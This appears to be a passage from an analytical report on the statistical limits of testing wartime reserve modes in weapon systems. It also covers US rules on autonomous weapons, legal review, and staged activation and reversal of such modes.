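Sixty clean trials in half of the missing conditions would help far more. They would bound failure there at 4.9 per cent and lower the total to about 6.1 per cent. The new total would hold with at least 90 per cent confidence instead of 95, because it relies on two bounds and either could be wrong.

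The least certain number is *w*, which nobody can measure before the war. Analysts can compare the test conditions with intelligence about the enemy, but the enemy's best-kept secrets will be missing from both. If *w* is 20 per cent, the total bound rises to 20.8 per cent, and the tests can no longer show that the mode meets the 82 per cent threshold.

The bound is a worst case, and the real failure rate may be much lower, since equipment often works in untested conditions. But anyone who uses a lower figure needs a reason to think that the untested conditions resemble the tested ones, which is the judgement of similarity that MacKenzie described.

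### Two papers on very high reliability

Two papers published in 1993 showed how quickly testing becomes impractical as the required failure rate falls. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers would wait about 1.1 million years for a single failure with one copy, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

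Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined ways to avoid such a long test. One is to record how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults and extend the trend. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last fault would take about 340,000 years to appear.

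Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that very reliable versions fail independently would take as long as testing the complete system.

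Testing faster than real time can help with slow systems. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that handles one input a day could reach the target in about 16 months of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. This could matter for decisions that a weapon rarely makes, but its owner would need a simulator that could present a realistic case and check the response that fast.

Littlewood and Strigini considered how much confidence a long run without failure should give someone who starts with no opinion about a program. Under one mathematical version of having no opinion, a program that has run for *t*<sub>0</sub> hours without failure has a chance of *t*<sub>0</sub>/(*t*<sub>0</sub> + *t*) of running for another *t* hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance is 91 per cent for another 100 hours, 50 per cent for another 1,000 and 9 per cent for another 10,000.

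They also found that repairs bring diminishing returns, because testers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In tests of a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and 130th failures, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so strictly speaking, the count of clean trials should start again after each repair.

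Many reserve modes do not need such high reliability. A jammer that fails once in 100 uses may be acceptable, and Littlewood and Strigini note that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because designers trade some safety for protection against the enemy. The limits of testing matter more when a large force lets its weapons fire without approval. Suppose 100 batteries operate this way for 30 days, and commanders accept a 10 per cent chance of at least one attack on a friendly aircraft. The allowed rate is then one attack in about 680,000 hours of operation. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence takes about 2 million hours without such an attack, or more than two years with all 100 batteries running in wartime conditions.

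In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and found its basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then had to ask whether they could trust the simulator and the program that judged its results. Littlewood and Strigini also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

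According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the civil avionics standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development records, because the available methods did not produce trustworthy results. By contrast, IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, although it acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

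### What prior evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and then uses the test results to update those probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini used this method to show that an assessor who sees a program run for 1,000 hours without failure can give it an even chance of lasting a million hours only if they gave it almost an even chance before the test.

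A complete prior is hard to justify because it assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs that the evidence supports, then calculates the worst result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

Zhao and colleagues applied this method to driverless cars. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90 per cent sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is 10 per cent sure needs 476 million.

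The same formula applies to a reserve mode. Suppose its engineers aimed for a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, and an assessor wants to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 per cent. In the worst case, the rate is either exactly 0.1 per cent or just above 1 per cent. Each clean trial then multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by 0.999/0.99. An assessor who starts 90 per cent sure has odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1, which takes 83 clean trials. Starting at 50 per cent takes 326 trials, and starting at 10 per cent takes 569. The classical calculation requires 299.

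A strong prior can replace more than 200 trials, so it needs good evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest drawing that evidence from verification of simple safety subsystems, simulation without failures and the record of similar systems. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, add successful operation in other environments, detailed analysis of parts of the code and the quality of the development process. If the assessor uses simulated runs to support the prior, he or she can't also count them as trials.

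The record of similar systems is especially hard to use as evidence for reserve modes. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula for an assessor who starts with no knowledge of a development method and then sees it succeed in all *n* earlier projects. The assessor should expect the next project to succeed with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so reaching 90 per cent takes eight successes in a row. An office that develops reserve modes may have built more than eight, but if none has been used against an enemy, nobody knows how many were successes.

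Researchers have also studied how much old evidence about driverless cars is worth after conditions change. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death. It needs another 19 million miles without a death in a second city if the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the second city is no more dangerous, and about 170 million if the assessor is only 80 per cent sure.

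*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a numerical example in which the car and city stay the same but the season changes. Difficult scenarios fall from 14 per cent of driving in winter to 9 per cent in summer, and the assessor is 90 per cent sure that summer is no worse. Even so, a thousand winter scenarios without a failure replace only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less.

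A force that relies on peacetime trials has to infer how a system will perform in harder conditions from how it performed in easier ones. Difficult conditions become more common in war, and the system itself changes when specialists load the withheld files. This method would give peacetime trials little weight unless the assessor believed that war is no worse than the trial conditions, and that belief would be hard to defend.

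Poor records can also produce false confidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Analysis that ignored the type of failure suggested that confidence could recover after one failure, but in one version that included it, no number of later successes could restore 95 per cent confidence. A weapon's test log should therefore record whether each error was an attack on a friend or a failure to engage an enemy.

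Confidence is also harder to justify when test outcomes are correlated. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), when prior evidence is weak, a longer run without failures can eventually reduce confidence. This is because easy conditions can persist for a long time, as they might during thousands of hours of quiet patrols, and even an unreliable program may run through them without failing.

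### Claims that tests can and cannot settle

| Claim | What tests can show | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| A specified fault is absent | Whether the fault appears in the conditions that should trigger it | Faults that nobody specified |
| The system enforces its limits | Whether it blocks prohibited transmissions and shots | Limits that nobody set |
| The fallback mode works | How reliably the system returns to it | Starting states that nobody tried |
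| The mode defeats modelled threats | Its success rate against the models | Whether the enemy resembles the models |
| The mode defeats an enemy who adapts | Some of its weaknesses | What the enemy will find and exploit |
| The mode works with systems never tested alongside it | How each system behaves alone | How the systems affect one another |

Tests are most convincing for narrow claims that engineers can state in advance. For example, one laboratory run with the real setting can show whether the pulse count described earlier overflows. Engineers can also support a proof that transmitter power stays within a limit by taking measurements on the real transmitter. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, partly because this makes them easier to check.

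A fallback mode, the known configuration to which a crew can return, has already accumulated operating hours in peacetime, so the tests need to cover the return itself. If engineers drew 299 starting states from those likely in war and every return succeeded, they could claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one return in 100 would fail.

Test results against modelled threats are only as reliable as the models. Suppose a jammer succeeds in 299 varied trials against simulated radars, and analysts think there is a 10 per cent chance that the simulations are badly wrong. The earlier formula again gives 10.9 per cent, with *w* now standing for that chance. But while conditions missing from the tests cause occasional failures throughout a war, a wrong model of the enemy's main radar could make every jammer fail on the first night.

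An enemy who adapts can choose the conditions after seeing how a mode behaves, so testers have no fixed operational profile to sample. A weakness that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 74 per cent chance of never appearing in 299 trials, but an enemy who discovers it can present that case every time. Specialists who play the enemy may discover it first. If they find nothing, the force has some reassurance but no estimate of the failure rate. Detection rates for unseen signals have a similar limit.

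Testing systems one at a time does not show how two systems interfere with each other. Joint rehearsals do, but forces hold few of them in order to keep the reserve modes secret. If a force rehearses the full change to the war configuration ten times without a failure, the chance that the next rehearsal fails could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that figure, the force would have to rehearse more often, which risks exposing the mode, or switch fewer systems at once.

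## Approving, switching on and reversing a withheld mode

Officials approve a reserve mode in peacetime, based on its test results. A commander, who is usually not one of those officials, later orders crews to switch it on, perhaps after years of changes to the surrounding software. The commander may have only hours to decide.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rules are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive requires realistic testing and requires a weapon to finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do so, it must stop or request operator input. The weapon's controls must display the system's status and give trained operators a clear way to switch functions on and off.

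Some autonomous weapons go through two reviews by senior officials, one before formal development and one before fielding. Three officials conduct each review, and the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. At the second review, the officials check, among other things, that lawyers have approved the weapon and that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

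Many reserve modes would never reach these officials, because the directive exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected
- operator-supervised weapons that protect bases or crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks by engaging equipment
- operator-supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles or vessels in the same way
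- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment, which would seem to include most jammers

An air-defence battery that fires unless its operator objects probably falls under the second exemption while it defends a base. Commanders need specific approval to use it for anything outside the exemptions.

The first exemption applies only if a weapon has no mode in which its owner intends it to act autonomously. A missile launcher that needs approval before every shot in peacetime would therefore lose the exemption if it had a withheld mode that skipped this step. Reviewers can apply that rule only if they know about the mode. People also disagree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), which calls for the definitions to be updated.

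The rules on re-testing fit reserve modes better. After a weapon's first operational tests, engineers must check that later software changes have not weakened critical safety features, and must identify any new "operating state". Each new state gets its own tests if DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, orders them. A change in how the system moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system. A war configuration looks like a new operating state, and switching it on is a new transition. An approval that covers only peacetime operation therefore leaves both untested.

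The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review required by Directive 3000.09 in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised this waiver as a significant loophole. It does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a commander who hears that officials have "waived 3000.09" should still ask for the test results.

Nobody outside the government can say how the senior review works in practice. A spokesperson told Breaking Defense in 2019 that no weapon had been required to go through it. The outlet later noted that this could mean no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or that any that did had received waivers.

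### Changes to the rules in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by early September 2026, and annual reviews after that. No revised text appears to have become public by early November, so the 2023 version is still the best public guide. The memorandum also calls for military AI to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action.

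Congress may add its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July, a Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September telling Pentagon officials to approve counter-drone weapons faster, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Officials must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a weapon, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a corrected version in November, probably of the same memo.

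The services must not review a weapon's safety twice for the same "system, configuration and use case", except when an important change has added a risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. On a plain reading, this rule allows a second review of a launcher with a reserve mode, because its war configuration is not the one that peacetime reviewers approved. But for that review to happen, someone has to know that the configurations differ and be willing to cause a delay.

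### Legal review of a software or data change

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state does not have to publish the result, so it can review a mode and still keep it secret. The United States has not ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own policy.

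Article 36 does not mention software. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2006 guide to legal reviews of weapons covers existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function. Directive 3000.09 also requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Neither document specifies whether a new data file counts as a modification. The Air Force exempts mission data from its modification rules, but that exemption concerns engineering paperwork and does not settle the legal question.

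A sensible test is whether the change affects what the weapon may attack, how well it can distinguish targets from civilians, or what harm it does nearby. The table applies this test to some hypothetical changes.

| Change | New legal review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A better way for a missile to reject flares | Probably not | It attacks the same targets, unless missiles that miss now fall somewhere else |
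| A new pulse pattern for a known enemy radar | Probably not | The weapon could already attack that radar |
| A library entry that makes a type of ship a target | Yes | Civilians may use similar ships |
| A wider range for urgent targets | Yes, if it reaches civil air routes | The rule now applies to different aircraft |
| A retrained recognition model | Yes, if it may attack without approval | Its errors may fall on different objects |

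Legal review of every file would be too slow in wartime. The counter-drone memo sets a general target of 10 days for a review, while the Air Force aims to release an emergency reprogramming change within 24 hours. Lawyers can instead approve limits in advance, such as the kinds of target, the areas and the minimum evidence for firing. Engineers could then change anything within those limits without a new review. The limits need the same protection as the transmitter limits on an adaptive jammer, because the approval would be meaningless if a data file could alter them.

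### Review by the few people who may know

Governments protect their most sensitive projects by restricting them to named people. The United States calls this a special access programme, and a top-secret clearance alone does not give access to one. If a mode belongs to such a programme, many of the testers, lawyers and crews who would normally find its faults may not know it exists.

If each reviewer independently has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a particular fault, the chance that at least one notices it is 97 per cent with ten reviewers and 66 per cent with three. The real difference could be greater, because a small group that has worked together for years is likely to share assumptions.

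Specialists outside the group also ask different questions. A radar engineer may consider a faster pulse rate purely technical and never mention it to a lawyer. In the earlier example, that change could make a distant aircraft appear close enough to count as urgent. The lawyer needed to know that range errors could affect the decision to fire, even without knowing the pulse rate.

A force can tell reviewers what a mode does without revealing its secret values. The lawyer would learn which objects the weapon treats differently in war, and the crew would learn what changes on their screens. Someone with full access has to write these descriptions, and any mistakes would mislead everyone who relies on them. At least one tester, one lawyer and one experienced operator should therefore have full access to the mode, and none of them should work for the office that built it.

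### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

DOT&E approves operational test plans for major US weapons and reports the results to the secretary of defense and Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered its staff cut from 94 to 46. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that were not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

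Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee important programmes properly. The cuts matter particularly for reserve modes because, under Directive 3000.09, new operating states are re-tested "as directed by" DOT&E, which depends on its staff noticing the change. With half the staff, fewer people there are likely to have access to any one secret programme.

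Each military service has its own test organisation, but a service that wants a weapon in the field has an interest in the test result, which is why Congress created an independent office in 1983. Supporters of the cuts have a fair point about duplicated paperwork, and they can argue that slow approval also leads to deaths.

The office has since published its assessments for fiscal year 2025, including the criticism of the F-35 described earlier. Responsibility for testing autonomous weapons may shift further. In September 2026 Hegseth started work on a proposed command for autonomous warfare, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. Such a command would have better access to the weapons and their crews than DOT&E has, but it would be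 judging equipment it had asked for.

### Rehearsing the switch with harmless data

A force can practise switching to a war configuration without using the secret files. The US Air Force rehearses its reprogramming cycle under the code name Serene Byte and makes real changes under another name, Pacer Ware, so that nobody confuses the two.

For a reserve mode, the reprogramming centre would prepare a substitute file that matches the real one in format and size but contains invented radars. It would send the file through the usual classified network. Crews would load it, confirm the edition, operate with it for several hours and then return to their normal configuration. An opponent who observed this would learn how long the process takes but nothing about the mode.

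Exercises that measure only the loading time will miss much of what goes wrong. Crews also need to practise:

- checking every file and setting, including those that did not change
- reading wartime screens and alarms with a realistic number of aircraft in view
- working beside units that have not switched yet
- stopping the mode and returning to the fallback mode, at night and with part of the crew absent
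- telling neighbouring units what they have done when the data link is down

Organisers can hide faults in some of the substitute files, such as an old edition or a missing entry for a friendly aircraft, and count how many the crews find. If a crew finds only six of ten, the force learns that its checks miss faults, which a smooth exercise would not have shown. Organisers have to control these files strictly, because a faulty file left on a real weapon could cause the damage the exercise was meant to prevent.

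### Switching on in stages

Software companies often release an update to a few users first and watch for trouble before giving it to the rest. A force can do the same with a reserve mode:

1. **Load and verify.** Crews load the war files on every system but leave the mode off. They confirm the edition of each file and send the result to someone who compares all the reports.
2. **Shadow run.** Specialists compare the withheld logic's decisions on live signals with those of the usual logic.
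3. **Enable on a few systems.** Two or three units use the mode in a small area for a fixed time. The mode switches itself off at the end unless the commander renews it.
4. **Compare.** A neighbouring unit in the old configuration watches the same aircraft, and specialists look for differences.
5. **Widen or revert.** The commander adds more units or returns the first ones to the fallback mode.

Friendly signatures need a different order. If fighters will transmit a new pattern in war, every battery must be able to recognise it before the first fighter uses it. The force should therefore activate these signatures everywhere first and remove them last. Otherwise, a battery that returned to its peacetime files would no longer recognise its own side's aircraft. During a war, the right fallback is therefore usually the peacetime logic with the wartime list of friendly signatures, and testers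 need to have tried that combination.

Each stage can find only fairly common faults. If the mode mislabels one friendly aircraft in 100, a stage that includes 100 separate friendly aircraft has only a 63 per cent chance of revealing the fault. Three batteries that watch the same 100 aircraft do not provide 300 separate cases. Staging is better at limiting harm, because a faulty file on two batteries can do much less damage than one on thirty.

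### Signs that call for reversal

A commander under attack will explain away bad news, so the force should agree before the crisis on which warning signs to act on and how to respond.

| Sign | Response | Could an enemy cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| The mode labels a confirmed friendly or civilian aircraft as hostile | Stop the mode on every unit with the same file | Yes, by imitating hostile signals, but stop anyway |
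| A file or setting is not the expected edition | Stop the mode on that unit and check the others | Only by breaking into the network |
| Two radars place one aircraft far apart | Stop the mode on the unit that has switched | Yes, with false echoes |
| Tracks appear that no other sensor can see | Require approval for every shot, then investigate | Yes |
| Friend-or-foe replies drop sharply | Require approval for every shot, then investigate | Yes, by jamming |
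| The computer restarts or falls behind | Stop the mode on that unit | Only by overloading it |

Switching a withheld mode off should require less authority than switching it on. A general may have to order the mode on, but any operator who sees a friendly aircraft labelled as a missile should be able to switch it off without asking. Some operators will do this needlessly and lose a few minutes of the mode's use, but waiting for permission can lead to the loss of an aircraft, as the five-minute delay aboard the *Gettysburg* suggests.

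Reversal also needs its own tests. When Knight Capital removed new code, it spread its fault to seven more servers, so engineers should check what each system does after crews take the war files off. They should avoid repairing the mode on the spot. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, if they use AI tools to write an urgent fix, Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require a person to review and approve any change to a safety-critical function. The rules also bar developers from putting non-public code into AI services outside approved department systems, which matters even more when the code is secret.

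### Three objections to staging

Staging may give the enemy time to learn, but only once the first units transmit, because loading files and shadow running reveal nothing over the air. If surprise would last two weeks, six hours of limited use takes up less than 2 per cent of it. But those hours may matter far more than the rest if the enemy is planning one large raid and can change the plan after recording the new signal. A force can reduce this risk by enabling the withheld engagement logic first, with ordinary radar signals, and the new waveform last. For a jammer meant to blind an enemy's defences during a single surprise attack, there may be no useful way to stage the transmission, in which case the commander has to rely on closed tests.

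Crews may also lack the time for staging. Suppose that staging delays full use by 12 hours, and that a raid in that time would cause three more major losses, such as aircraft, than if every battery had switched at once. Suppose too that switching all at once carries a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault that causes ten such losses, and that staging would catch four such faults in five. Staging then prevents an expected 0.4 losses (0.05 × 10 × 0.8). The delay adds expected losses of three times the chance of a raid, so staging is better only if that chance is below about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show why a fixed rule in favour of staging would be a mistake. A force can reduce the risk by loading and shadow running the mode as tension rises, before anyone expects an attack within hours.

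The most awkward objection is that an enemy may try to force batteries into the fallback mode, which he has had years to study. If he learns that missing friend-or-foe replies make them revert, he can jam the replies and then attack. Ignoring missing replies would be worse, because a real fault can look exactly the same. Under some rows of the table, batteries therefore lose only the permission to fire automatically and keep the secret waveform running. The enemy then faces a slower defence, but not one he already knows how to beat. In a heavy raid, the delay may still let some of his missiles through.

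### Twenty-four hours with twelve batteries

Suppose twelve air-defence batteries protect three air bases, and intelligence officers expect an attack within two days. The war configuration has a full threat library, a higher radar pulse rate, a limit of 40 kilometres instead of 25 for urgent targets, and permission to fire unless the operator objects.

| Hour | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Three teams load the war files on all twelve batteries and activate only the friendly signatures | One battery has an old threat library, and its crew reloads it |
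| 3–6 | All twelve shadow-run the war logic | It treats 14 of 240 aircraft differently. The 40-kilometre rule explains 13, and the other is a friendly tanker that it lists as unknown |
| 6 | The commander moves the tanker's route out of range and asks for a corrected library | The reprogramming centre needs up to a day |
| 7 | Two coastal batteries enable the mode over open sea for two hours, with approval for every shot | After 20 minutes, one shows an aircraft at 20 kilometres that a neighbour in the old mode shows at 70 |
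| 7–10 | Both crews stop the mode within ten seconds, and engineers look for the cause | The range-correction setting is missing on that battery and on one other |
| 10–12 | The two batteries try again | They agree with the neighbour on all 80 aircraft |
| 12 | Four more batteries enable the mode, and the first fighters use their wartime pattern | Every battery recognises the fighters |
| 14 | The enemy attacks, and friend-or-foe replies fail across the area | The six batteries keep the mode and still need approval for every shot |
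| 18 | Four more batteries enable the mode | Two stay in the fallback mode for comparison |
| 24 | The commander considers automatic fire | He refuses until the replies work and the tanker is in the library |

The first check did not catch the missing setting because crews had confirmed the edition of the threat library but not the edition of the settings file. If all twelve batteries had switched at hour 3 with permission to fire automatically, two of them would have treated an aircraft 70 kilometres away as urgent. The neighbouring battery still in the old mode revealed the error, which is a good reason to keep some units in the old mode at every stage.

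After eighty aircraft without a disagreement, the error rate could still have been as high as almost 4 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The commander knew this risk and could have misjudged it, but he widened the mode because operators were approving each shot and an attack was near.

Because the switch was staged, half of the batteries were still in the old mode, which the enemy knew, when the raid came. The new pulse rate might have caused the loss of friend-or-foe replies. The crews could check by returning one battery at a time to the old pulse rate for a minute, and then all six together if the raid allowed. If the replies came back, the new mode was interfering with them; otherwise, enemy jamming was the more likely cause.

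### Questions for anyone who claims that the mode is ready

1. Which software version and which edition of every file did you test, and what has changed since?
2. Which differences between peacetime and war have no test behind them, and who accepted that risk?
3. How many independent trials included a friendly or civilian aircraft that the mode could have hit?
4. Why do you believe that the test conditions resemble the war you expect?
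5. Which approval or exemption under Directive 3000.09 covers the withheld mode itself?
6. What did the lawyers know about the mode, and which changes would require them to look again?
7. Which independent tester, lawyer and operator have seen all of it?
8. When did the crews who will use it last practise switching it on and off, and what went wrong?
9. What happens if only half of the force switches, or if one unit goes back?
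10. Who can stop the mode without asking permission?
11. Which of the signs for stopping it could an enemy fake?
12. What test result would have made you report that the mode was not ready?
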